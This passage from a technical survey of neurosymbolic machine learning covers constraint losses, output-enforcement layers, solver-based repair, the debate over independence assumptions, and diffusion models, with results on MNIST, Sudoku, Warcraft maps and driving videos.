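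Semantic loss helps most when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 100 images and used the rest without labels, with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. The loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the labels, it made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it). On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels and gave no gain with all of them. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% on MNIST with 100 labels, so most of the benefit there came from making the network predict one class confidently. The unlabelled images came from the same collection as the labelled ones. On unlabelled images from a new setting, the class the network rates most likely is more often wrong, and the loss still reinforces it.

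Other penalties use fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For the rule that a light is not both red and green, with outputs of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, the Łukasiewicz version gives a penalty of 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, the product version gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the Gödel version gives the smaller of the two outputs, 0.6. Xu and colleagues point out that a fuzzy penalty can differ between logically equivalent forms of the same rule. Semantic loss is the same for every equivalent form because it depends only on which outputs the rule allows.

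### Layers that admit only valid outputs

A semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) conditions on K while the network is running. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define it as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{1}\{(x, y) \models K\}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{1}\{(x, y) \models K\}$$

where q is the network's distribution over outputs. With independent probabilities for the three colours, this gives the last column of the table, and the layer returns the most probable valid output, red. An SPL can also use a richer q that represents correlations between labels. It stores q and the rule as two circuits, similar to the diagrams in DeepProbLog. If the circuits divide up the variables in compatible ways, a single pass over their product gives Z exactly. The time is proportional to the size of the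 product, which can be very large for complicated rules.

Some layers avoid this sum by setting the outputs one at a time. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, describe two of them, CCN+ for yes-or-no labels and the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) for real numbers. CCN+ needs the labels in a fixed order. Before training, it works backwards through this order to derive extra rules ensuring that any valid choice of the earlier labels leaves a valid choice for the later ones. At prediction time, it works forwards and changes a label only if the earlier labels require it.

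The order in which CCN+ processes the traffic light's colours affects its output. If the order is red, amber, green, then red stays on and amber has to go off. In the reverse order, green is off, amber stays on and red has to go off, although red is more probable than amber.

CASPER (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) is a newer layer that extends this approach to variables with many values, such as digits. At each step, it selects the most probable value that the earlier choices still permit. It then makes the smallest change to the probabilities that makes this value the most probable, or a fast approximation of that change. In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and K requires the first value. CASPER returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, whereas conditioning on K would give the first value a probability of 1. CASPER's output probabilities therefore show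 which value it selected, but they are a poor measure of how likely that value is to be right.

### Repairing the output with a solver

A solver can also search all the labels at once for the cheapest set of changes that makes the output valid:

$$\hat{y}' = \arg\min_{y \models K} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}\{y_i \neq \hat{y}_i\}$$

Here ŷ is the network's output and w_i is the penalty for changing label i. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, a standard form for which fast solvers exist. The rules become clauses that the solver must satisfy, and each predicted label becomes a clause that it may violate with penalty w_i. The solver can run without access to the network's internals.

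If every label change carries the same penalty, "red and amber" has two equally good repairs, because removing either colour takes one change. The network's confidence can break the tie. If the penalty for changing a label is the absolute value of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for that label, the penalty is 0.20 for removing amber and 0.41 for removing red, so the solver returns red. With these penalties, the repair is always the most probable valid output if the label probabilities are independent, because each change divides the output's probability by the odds of the label's original value.

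A solver that searches all the labels at once can avoid large unnecessary changes. Suppose label A requires labels B, C and D, and the network predicts A alone. If all label changes are penalized equally, the solver removes A. A layer that settles A first keeps it and must then add B, C and D. If none of the four labels is true, the solver corrects the network's one error, while the layer adds three more. In their experiments with CCN+, Buleshnyi and colleagues first settle the labels that occur in the most clauses, which here would be A.

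### What enforcement guarantees

Let y* be the true output for an input x, and suppose that y* satisfies K. Conditioning on K divides its probability by Z(x), which is at most 1, so

$$p(y^* \mid x, K) = \frac{q(y^* \mid x)}{Z(x)} \;\geq\; q(y^* \mid x)$$

In the first traffic-light image, every valid output becomes 1/0.459 = 2.18 times as probable. A fully correct prediction also stays correct because it satisfies K. Repair leaves it unchanged, and if it was the most probable of all outputs, it is still the most probable of the valid ones. This argument makes no assumption about where x comes from, so it holds for fog, a new camera or any other shift, as long as the true output still satisfies K.

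It follows that enforcement cannot reduce the share of outputs that are correct in every label. Every invalid output contains an error, so enforcement can only gain from changing it. If v is the share of outputs that are invalid and r is the share of these that enforcement makes fully correct, then

$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{accuracy before} + v \times r$$

Even with this guarantee, the system can return a wrong output. If the light in the first image was green, conditioning raises the probability of the true output from 0.018 to 0.039, but the system still returns red.

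Repair can also make individual labels less accurate. Suppose the network gives a second light probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so that no colour passes the threshold. Red is the most probable valid output, so a solver that takes the probabilities into account switches red on. If the light was green, the original output had one error, the missing green, and the repaired output adds a second, the false red. Conditioning on the constraint still raises the probability of the true output from 0.144 to 0.32.

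When every change costs the same, this damage has a limit. Let d count the labels on which two outputs differ. The repaired output ŷ' is at least as close to ŷ as any other valid output, including y*, so

$$d(\hat{y}', y^*) \;\leq\; d(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) + d(\hat{y}, y^*) \;\leq\; 2\, d(\hat{y}, y^*)$$

Repair can therefore at most double the number of wrong labels, as it did for the second light. This limit doesn't apply to a layer that sets labels in a fixed order; in the earlier example, such a layer turned one error into four.

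All of this depends on the true output satisfying K. British traffic lights show red and amber together just before green, so a system built for lights that show one colour at a time would fail on them. The network's most probable output for the first image was "red and amber", which could be right in Britain, but enforcement gives it a probability of zero.

### Why training with a constraint gives no such guarantee

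The proof relies on an operation that the system performs on every new input. A constraint loss applies only during training, and Belle and Marcus (2026) warn in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that a trained network's outputs may contradict the knowledge in its loss function.

Konathala and colleagues tested the two stages separately with CASPER. A network had to draw the path with the lowest total weight across a terrain map from the game Warcraft II. They counted a path as valid if it was connected, stayed on the map and reached the goal, and as optimal if no valid path had a lower weight. The table gives the percentages of valid and optimal paths for two map sizes.

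| Use of the layer | Valid, 12 × 12 | Optimal, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Optimal, 30 × 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| In training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| At prediction only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| In both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from using the layer at prediction time. A network trained with the layer but run without it did about as well as one that never had it. On the larger maps, every path was valid but only about one in eight was optimal, so a user who checked only validity would greatly overestimate the system's performance.

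Enforcement also takes time. CCN+ reached 100% valid and 74.2% optimal paths on the small maps but exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on the large ones. The SPL exceeded the limit on both sizes. Ahmed and colleagues report perfect validity on Warcraft maps with the SPL, so the result probably also depends on how one encodes the path rule. Konathala and colleagues describe the path as a step-by-step walk.

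A constraint layer improves accuracy less when a solver runs after it. In a Sudoku test by Konathala and colleagues, one network reads the given digits, another completes the board, a third deletes unreliable cells, and a conventional solver fills in the rest. With CASPER added after the second network, 66.0% of boards were correct at that stage, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch, an approximate method with no guarantee. After the solver ran, the figures were 84.7% and 81.0%.

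### Rules for driving video

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each road user or traffic light in a frame has a box around it, and a network must choose among 41 labels for its type, action and location. Most rules forbid two labels from applying to the same box, such as red light and green light. Others connect actions to road users, for example by requiring anything crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label sets.

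Six standard video networks broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Many of these violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. One rule requires at least one road user or light, and another requires a location for every road user. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and the average prediction broke about two. All six networks also produced real contradictions, sometimes reporting a light as both red and green.

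Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried fuzzy losses, repair and combinations of the two. One repair method changed as few labels as possible. Another penalized changes more heavily for labels that the network usually predicts well and is confident about in that case. They measured frame mean average precision, which scores how well the network ranks the boxes for each label and then averages over the labels. The table gives the average over the six networks, counting a predicted box as a match only if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

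| Method | Average score | Networks improved | Output always valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 29.57 | | No |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Repair weighted by reliability | 29.64 | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 30.25 | 4 of 6 | No |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted repair | 30.35 | 5 of 6 | Yes |

Repair with the fewest changes lowered every network's score. Giunchiglia and colleagues had kept only rules that every correct label set in the dataset satisfied, so repair never spoiled a fully correct prediction. But the score counts each label separately, so repair can still lower it, as it did with the second traffic light. Weighting the changes by reliability prevented this drop but barely raised the scores. These figures use the best of nine thresholds, which slightly favours the repairs.

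The loss, by contrast, raised accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, but none of the fuzzy losses significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

Pryor (2024), in *Foundations of Neural-Symbolic AI*, obtained a similar result with a different network and a constrained optimiser at prediction time. The share of frames without a violation rose from 27.5% to 100%, while F1, a score that combines missed and false detections, rose only from 0.457 to 0.461.

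The same optimiser improved accuracy much more on a version of digit addition in which the system is given the sum and has to read the digits, raising digit accuracy from 97.6% to 99.8%. If the sum is 8 and the network reads the second digit as 5 with high confidence, the first must be 3. By contrast, the rule that a light cannot be both red and green reveals an error but not which label is wrong, so the choice depends on the network's confidence. Pryor observes that constraints can improve accuracy when the network's confidence is accurate.

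### Varying how much the rules exclude

The rules written for one dataset have a fixed strictness. To vary it, Buleshnyi and colleagues built NeSySy, a program that generates learning tasks with random rules. In their main comparison, each task maps ten numbers to fifteen yes-or-no labels. Each rule is a clause that connects three labels, and the number of clauses per label determines how strict the rules are. To create the correct answers, a randomly trained network produces an output for each input, and a MaxSAT solver changes any invalid output to the nearest valid one.

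They compared an ordinary network with three extensions of it. The first adds a CCN+ layer in training and at prediction. The second uses the solver to repair the trained network's output. The third is a sequential model that predicts the labels one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, but never receives the rules. The table gives each extension's change in the percentage of fully correct outputs compared with the ordinary network, with standard errors.

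| Task | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 clauses per label | +1.02 ± 0.77 | +3.86 ± 0.53 | +7.48 ± 0.77 |
| 3 clauses per label | +0.02 ± 1.07 | +2.90 ± 0.56 | +6.16 ± 1.40 |
| 4 clauses per label | −1.58 ± 1.29 | +1.60 ± 0.62 | +3.14 ± 1.21 |
| 80 training examples | +0.82 ± 0.88 | +5.29 ± 0.88 | +8.36 ± 3.38 |
| 400 training examples | +0.02 ± 1.18 | +6.14 ± 0.31 | +9.40 ± 1.59 |
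| 4,000 training examples | −0.59 ± 0.92 | +2.91 ± 0.26 | +6.14 ± 0.29 |
| 16,000 training examples | −1.31 ± 0.62 | +1.70 ± 0.34 | +3.91 ± 0.46 |

The lower four rows all use two clauses per label. The gains are largest with moderately tight rules and few examples. Loose rules help less because they exclude few outputs. Very tight rules leave so few outputs (about 15 different ones in 3,000 samples at four clauses per label, compared with 75 at two) that an ordinary network can learn them from examples. More training data also reduces the gains, because the network makes fewer errors for the rules to correct.

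Solver repair improved results in every row, as the guarantee implies. At two clauses per label, 10.5% of the ordinary network's outputs broke the rules, and repair made about a third of these fully correct. NeSySy may overstate the benefit of this method, because its correct answers also come from nearest-valid repair.

The losses for CCN+ are small relative to their standard errors, and only the loss at 16,000 examples reaches two standard errors. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that the losses occur because CCN+ settles labels one at a time. That can explain a smaller gain than the solver's but not a real loss, because a layer that leaves valid outputs unchanged cannot make a fully correct output wrong. A real loss would have to come from training with the layer, which produces a different network. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it compares outputs of the same network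 with and without enforcement.

With real-valued outputs, the DRL did clearly worse than the ordinary network. At two clauses per variable, the DRL increased the average error by 0.381, while solver repair reduced it by 0.031. With tighter rules, preparing the DRL timed out. On the same tasks, as the rules became tighter, the ordinary network's predictions moved closer to the correct values but further from the nearest valid output.

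The sequential model gained more than either method that uses the rules, and at four clauses per label it never broke a rule. It can correct outputs that are valid but wrong, which repair leaves unchanged. However, its near-perfect validity was measured on familiar data. SATNet, which also learned its rules from examples, failed on nearly all Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair to the sequential model, which would guarantee valid outputs.

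They also compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network on tasks where the labels state only whether some hidden concepts satisfy a formula. DeepProbLog did better when the formula was moderately tight, and the two were about equal when it was very loose or very tight. A more complicated data-generating process hurt the ordinary network but hardly affected DeepProbLog. Giving both systems deeper networks closed most of the gap, so here the formula mainly made up for a lack of network capacity.

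### When the inputs shift

NeSySy draws its training and test examples from the same generated data, so its gains are in-distribution. The results on the Warcraft maps are also in-distribution, since the network for each map size trained on maps of that size.

One of Pryor's experiments comes closer to testing performance under distribution shift. A simulated robot has to find an object in an unknown building. Rules select the next area to explore by combining a map of what the robot has seen with a language model's predictions about where such objects are usually kept. This system succeeded in 44.0% of trials on one collection of buildings, HM3D, and 36.1% on another, MP3D. A neural system trained on HM3D succeeded in 25.5% of trials on HM3D and 15.3% on MP3D. The rule-based system's success rate fell less, but the two systems differ in much more than the rules. The collections also differ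 in difficulty-relevant ways, since MP3D has 21 kinds of target object and HM3D has six. The rules express preferences between places to search, so the result provides little evidence about constraint losses or layers.

Under shift, a network will probably produce more invalid outputs, which raises v in the formula for accuracy after enforcement and gives enforcement more to correct. Its probabilities will probably also become less reliable, which lowers r. The Warcraft results show how far r can fall when a network is weak. When applied only at prediction time, CASPER made about half of the invalid paths optimal on the small maps, but only about 7% on the large maps, where 94% of the network's paths were invalid.

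## Combining ambiguous readings with rules

Rule enforcement uses whatever probabilities the network supplies, and for an ambiguous input the network should spread them over several readings. Suppose a badly written digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and its neighbour is clearly a 2. If the system has to predict the total, the rule of addition gives two possible answers, 3 and 9, each with a probability of 0.5. If the system already has the total, 9, the same rule implies that the digit must be a 7, because 7 + 2 is 9.

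To settle the digit, the system conditions on K as before, but with the observed answer y as part of the condition:

$$p(c \mid x, y; K) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\; \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\; \mathbb{1}\{(c', y) \models K\}}$$

The pairs (1, 2) and (7, 2) start with a probability of 0.5 each. The indicator removes (1, 2), and the division raises (7, 2) to 1. In general, a rule removes ambiguity when it ties the uncertain reading to other evidence that fits only one of the alternatives. For example, the printed total on an invoice provides such evidence for a smudged price, which a list of prices without a total would lack.

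The other evidence may also be uncertain. Suppose the neighbour is a 2 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. If the total is 9, the possible pairs are (7, 2), with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and (1, 8), with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum makes the first digit a 7 with probability 0.9, as certain as its neighbour. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the neighbour was really an 8, the first digit is a 1, and the rule has cut the probability of the correct reading from 0.5 to 0.1. As with the second traffic light in the previous section, the probability of the complete correct output still rose, from 0.05 to 0.1.

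### Sudoku with handwritten digits

NeurASP's results with printed digits showed that the rules of Sudoku can correct misreadings. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, which usually provide plenty of evidence about a doubtful digit. If the digit could be a 1 or a 7 and neither causes a direct conflict, a solver can still try both and reject the one that leaves no solution.

*Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (2020) describes a puzzle task in which the rules are known and the given digits are handwritten images. The system succeeds if the puzzle it reads has the same solution as the real one. Since the solution includes the given digits, misreading even one causes failure.

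Even a low rate of reading errors can cause many wrong solutions. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (2021), a pretrained network read 98.70% of the digits in easy puzzles correctly, but the system solved only 68.9% of the puzzles. This is close to the 68% expected if each puzzle had 30 given digits and the errors were independent (0.987^30). In hard puzzles, the network read a smaller share of digits correctly (97.49%), but the system solved slightly more of the puzzles (70.0%), probably because hard puzzles have fewer given digits to misread.

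A solver can correct many of these failures if it can change the reader's output. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* presents a system that learns the rules from solved grids. In one test, the system also had to learn to read handwritten digits, with no labels for the handwritten cells in the training data. In the original version of this task, the solved grid revealed the value of every handwritten digit. The system learned the rules correctly, so its solver could replace digits that conflicted with them. The solver corrected 20% of the grids, and 93.3% were right in the end. The 20% is better evidence for the value of correction than comparing 93.3% with the 68.9% above, because the two systems had different training and puzzles.

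The images were ordinary MNIST digits, neither blurred nor partly hidden, so most of the corrections were probably of plain misreadings. Whether Sudoku rules can restore an unreadable digit depends on the other given digits. Some puzzles still have only one solution without it, so the solver can recover it. In a minimal puzzle, where every given digit is necessary, removing one allows additional solutions, each with a wrong digit in that cell. If one of these has a 7 where the true digit is a 1, the rules cannot settle an image that could be either.

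### One reading, a few readings or all of them

A program that receives only the extractor's best reading cannot use a rule in this way. In the first example, it gets either (1, 2) or (7, 2), depending on how the software breaks the tie. If it has to predict the total, it returns 3 or 9 without indicating that the digit was ambiguous. If it is given the total 9 and reads the digit as 1, it detects a contradiction but has no second reading to try. With the full distribution, the program can find the 7 when it knows the total, or show the user that both readings are equally likely and a better scan is needed when it doesn't.

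Keeping only the k most likely proofs, as Scallop does, is a compromise that works worst when many inputs are ambiguous at once. For example, ten digits that are each equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 have 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely readings. The total is 40 in the 252 readings with exactly five 7s, a probability of 0.246, and 16 in the 10 readings with exactly one 7, a probability of 0.010. A system that keeps three proofs per total gives both a probability of 3/1,024, or about 0.003. It gives the same value to all nine totals from 16 to 64, so it loses the information that 40 is about 25 times as likely as 16.

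Dropping proofs also affects training, because the label then supports only the readings in the remaining proofs. If the correct reading is outside the top k, a correct label does not raise that reading's probability.

On clear digits, the loss in accuracy is small. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) lists Scallop's accuracy at adding two four-digit numbers as 90.88%, compared with 91.65% to 93.5% for five other methods. With fifteen-digit numbers, Scallop timed out.

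### Why training rewards certainty

The calculations so far multiply the probabilities of separate digits, as DeepProbLog, Scallop and NeurASP normally do. This is correct only if the digits are conditionally independent, meaning that once the image is given, one digit's value provides no information about another's.

Suppose both digits could be a 1 or a 7, and the training label gives the total as 8. The pairs (1, 7) and (7, 1) fit equally well. Let a be the probability the network gives to a 7 in the first position and b the probability of a 7 in the second. Under independence,

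$$P(\text{total} = 8) = a(1-b) + b(1-a) = 1 - ab - (1-a)(1-b)$$

This probability reaches 1 only if ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) are both zero, so one digit must be certainly a 7 and the other certainly a 1. The table shows the training loss, the negative logarithm of this probability.

| a | b | Probability of the total 8 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.654 |
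| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probability of 0.5 for each digit accurately reflects the ambiguity, but it has the highest loss in the table. The network can lower its loss by committing to one order, although neither the images nor the label provides evidence for that order. The gradient is zero when a and b are both exactly 0.5, but if they differ even slightly, training moves towards the order that starts out more probable, as it did towards red in the previous section's traffic-light example.

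A model that assigns probabilities to whole pairs can avoid this. It can assign 0.5 to (1, 7), 0.5 to (7, 1) and 0 to every other pair. The total 8 then has a probability of 1 and the loss is zero, while each digit remains uncertain.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Its main example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not be on together. With independent probabilities p_r and p_g, the semantic loss is −log(1 − p_r p_g), which is zero only if p_r or p_g is zero. To reach zero loss, the model must be certain that one particular lamp is off. It can't give equal probability to "only red" and "only green" without also giving some to "both".

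The theorem uses implicants. An implicant is a set of values for some of the concepts that guarantees that the rule is satisfied, whatever values the other concepts take. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. An independent model reaches zero loss exactly when it is certain about some concepts and their values form an implicant. This is because an independent model that leaves several concepts open gives some probability to every combination of their values, so the rule has to allow all those combinations.

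For digit addition, every implicant fixes both digits, because changing one digit changes the sum. The points of zero loss are therefore isolated from one another. To move from one valid pair to another, the network has to pass through predictions with a higher loss, which makes an early wrong choice hard to undo. For a model that can represent any joint distribution, the loss is convex in the probabilities, so it has no such barriers. (It need not be convex in the network's weights.)

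Conditioning on the rule does not solve the problem for a model trained with the semantic loss, because that loss depends on the probabilities before conditioning. If both lamps have a probability of 0.5, conditioning makes the three permitted states equally likely, which is a reasonable expression of ignorance. But the forbidden state still has a probability of 0.25 before conditioning, so training continues to push the model towards certainty. A semantic probabilistic layer trained on fully labelled outputs differs because its loss is computed from the probabilities after conditioning.

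Van Krieken and colleagues also minimised the loss numerically, starting from distributions that gave the forbidden state a probability of 0.7. The independent models all ended with one lamp certainly off. The joint models reached many different mixtures of the three permitted states, but most put nearly all the probability on one of them. A joint model can represent uncertainty, but the semantic loss does not reward it for doing so. Adding a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread, counteracted the drift towards certainty.

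### The dispute over negative examples

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the problem comes from leaving out negative examples, which are inputs that break the rule and carry a label to that effect. With such examples, the loss for the traffic light becomes

$$L = -[y = 1]\log P(\text{rule holds}) - [y = 0]\log\big(1 - P(\text{rule holds})\big)$$

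where y is 1 if the lamps obey the rule and 0 if they do not. The 2024 analysis uses only the first term.

Faronius and Dos Martires tested this in DeepProbLog, using an MNIST image of a 1 for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off. The labels indicated only whether a pair obeyed the rule. Over 20 runs, the independent model learned to recognise all four combinations with high probability. When they removed the negative examples, the model predicted that both lamps were off whatever the images showed.

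The negative examples work because only one pair breaks the rule. A label of 0 means that both images show a 1, so the network learns what a 1 looks like. In a valid pair with one lamp on, it can then recognise the 1 and infer that the other image is a 0.

A joint network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse. It tended to put most of its probability on the same permitted combination for every valid pair. Faronius and Dos Martires explain this with an earlier "winner-take-all" theorem. Suppose a softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, produces the output. If S is the total probability of the acceptable combinations, gradient descent raises the score of acceptable combination m in proportion to

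$$p_m \,\frac{1-S}{S}$$

The combination that is already most probable gets the largest push, so its lead grows.

The criticism that the 2024 paper used a non-standard loss is only partly fair, because semantic loss as defined in the previous section also has no term for violations, and people use that form on unlabelled images. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that in such cases it is added to an ordinary loss on labelled images, which can keep the network from settling on an arbitrary answer. That defence is weaker when there are few labels or the unlabelled images look different from the labelled ones.

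Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answer that the traffic-light experiment avoids the difficult case because its labels determine what every digit means, which leaves no reasoning shortcut. They replaced the rule with XOR, where the label indicates whether two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, show different digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets all these labels right. All 20 runs of an independent model learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the swapped digits with high confidence. Training included both kinds of label, so a lack of negative examples cannot explain the result.

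An independent model can't represent the uncertainty that the XOR data justify. Giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 would put 0.25 on each of the four pairs, and the model would no longer predict the label. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent models can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in narrow cases, such as when a rule fixes one concept and leaves another unconstrained.

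They also compared an independent model with a joint network and a sequential one, which takes the first digit into account when predicting the second. They trained each with the semantic loss and with a "uniform" loss that favors equal probabilities for all readings consistent with the label. The table gives, in percent, digit accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Every model in the table predicted more than 99.7% of the labels correctly.

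| Model and loss | Digit accuracy, traffic light | Calibration error, traffic light | Digit accuracy, XOR | Calibration error, XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, semantic | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Sequential, semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

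The 45% for the independent model on XOR is an average of runs that read nearly every digit correctly and runs that read nearly every digit wrongly. The sequential model, although it can represent dependencies, behaved in the same way when trained with the semantic loss. Only the uniform loss made the models express doubt. On the traffic light, that loss asks for doubt that the data could have removed, and the sequential model's digit accuracy fell to 88.8%. No combination in the table is best on both tasks. A designer would have to know whether a task has a shortcut before choosing the loss. (The independent model learned neither task with the uniform loss.)

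The two sides are therefore largely right about different tasks. Sums of 1s and 7s are closer to the traffic light than to XOR, because totals of 2 and 14 each have only one reading. An independent model can learn from these totals to read clear digits, but labels on other images cannot reveal what the writer of a truly ambiguous digit meant. Van Krieken and colleagues note that when something blocks part of a self-driving car's view, the correct distribution over the hidden concepts may contain dependencies that an independent model cannot represent. If exactly one of two lamps is known to be lit but glare hides which, giving each lamp an independent probability of 0.5 wrongly puts 0.25 on "both" and 0.25 on "neither".

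Researchers still disagree about what DeepProbLog can represent. Faronius and Dos Martires argue that its independent choices do not limit it, because a program in a full programming language can build any distribution from them. For the total of 8, a programmer could add a hidden coin flip, with heads meaning (1, 7) and tails meaning (7, 1). Van Krieken and colleagues agree but reply that people usually run these systems with the benchmark's fixed program, which has no such coin flip. Marra and colleagues also call independence a modelling choice. They list several systems that represent joint distributions, including the training method behind the handwritten Sudoku result above.

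Adding coins by hand becomes impractical when there are many concepts. The 2024 paper shows that a mixture of two independent models is enough to connect the separate points of zero loss. But it also shows that the number of components needed to represent every mixture of valid readings can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

A neurosymbolic diffusion model represents dependencies by filling in the concepts step by step. It starts with every concept masked, or hidden. At each step the network receives the image and the concepts filled in so far, and it predicts the rest. For the two digits that add up to 8, it might first draw a 7 for the first digit, with a probability of 0.5. It then looks at the image again, with the 7 filled in, and can give the second digit a probability close to 1 of being a 1:

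$$p(c_1, c_2 \mid x) = p(c_1 \mid x)\; p(c_2 \mid c_1, x)$$

Repeating the process gives (7, 1) about half the time and (1, 7) the other half. The system applies the rule to each sampled reading and returns the most frequent answer, which here is always 8. In larger problems, the network can fill in several concepts in one step. It treats these concepts as independent within the step so that each step takes little computation, and it captures the dependencies between concepts over the sequence of steps.

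Training is harder because the data contain no concept labels. For each training image, the model draws complete readings and favours those whose output agrees with the label. It then masks each concept with a randomly chosen probability t and learns to restore what is missing. Apart from some averaging, the loss that van Krieken and colleagues use is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\gamma_c}{t}\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c^t, x) \;-\; \gamma_y \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid c^t, x)\right] - \gamma_H H$$

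where c^t is the partly masked reading, y_j is one part of the label, such as one digit of the total, and the γs are weights. The first term rewards restoring the masked concepts, and the second rewards predictions that lead to the right answer under the rule. The entropy H rewards spreading probability over several readings, which works against the winner-take-all effect. In one version of the model, H measures the spread over readings consistent with the label. A cheaper version measures it over all readings.

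The method needs either a rule that compiles into an efficient circuit or an answer that divides into parts, so that a partly right sampled reading can still guide training. The results are also sensitive to the weight on H, since too high a weight makes training very slow and too low a weight may leave the model badly calibrated.

On ordinary digit addition, where the digits do not depend on one another, the diffusion model was about as accurate as an approximate method that assumes independence (77.3% and 76.8% for fifteen-digit numbers). It had a clearer advantage on the 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, where it found a lowest-cost path on 97.4% of them, compared with 93.7% for the best alternative. This task is easier than CASPER's on the same kind of map, because the network only estimates the cost of each square and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path.

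### Results on shifted data

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the model under distribution shift on MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, two versions of digit addition in which the training sums do not determine the value of each digit image. The table shows the MNIST-Half results in percent.

| Model | Sums correct, familiar data | Sums correct, shifted data | Digits correct, shifted data | Calibration error of digits, shifted data |
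| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 5.8 | 39.0 | 86.7 |
| Semantic loss | 99.6 | 0.5 | 38.9 | 88.0 |
| Diffusion, H over all readings | 99.1 | 10.9 | 57.2 | 32.8 |
| Diffusion, H over consistent readings | 99.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 11.2 |

All four models perform almost perfectly on familiar data. On shifted data, the two independent models get nearly all the sums wrong and remain very confident about the digits. The better diffusion model still gets more than 70% of the sums wrong, but its confidence is a far better guide to which digit predictions to trust. BEARS, an ensemble of independent models, is also less overconfident, with a calibration error of about 38%, but it is hardly more accurate than DeepProbLog.

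On MNIST-Even-Odd, the better diffusion model read 14.3% of the shifted digits correctly and DeepProbLog read 7.5%. The diffusion model got almost no shifted sums right, while DeepProbLog got 7.3% right. Even on familiar sums, DeepProbLog's accuracy was only 70.8%. The paper reports the same shifted calibration error for the diffusion model on both tasks, 11.17 ± 1.35, which may be a copying mistake.

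The gains also appeared on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images, although that test had no shift. The diffusion model's F1 score for concepts was 18.5, compared with 10.4 for DeepProbLog, and its calibration error was 18.9%, compared with 38.9%. Its F1 score for driving actions was slightly lower than DeepProbLog's, at 61.7 compared with 63.7.

Van Krieken and colleagues then tried other ways of turning the sampled readings into an answer, so using many readings can be compared directly with using one. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on MNIST-Half for both versions of the model.

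| How the system chooses the answer | Consistent readings, familiar | Consistent readings, shifted | All readings, familiar | All readings, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the rule to every sample, then vote | 99.1 | 28.5 | 99.1 | 11.0 |
| Take the most common pair, then apply the rule | 98.9 | 28.5 | 99.3 | 15.7 |
| Take the most common value of each digit, then apply the rule | 60.2 | 33.2 | 79.4 | 44.1 |

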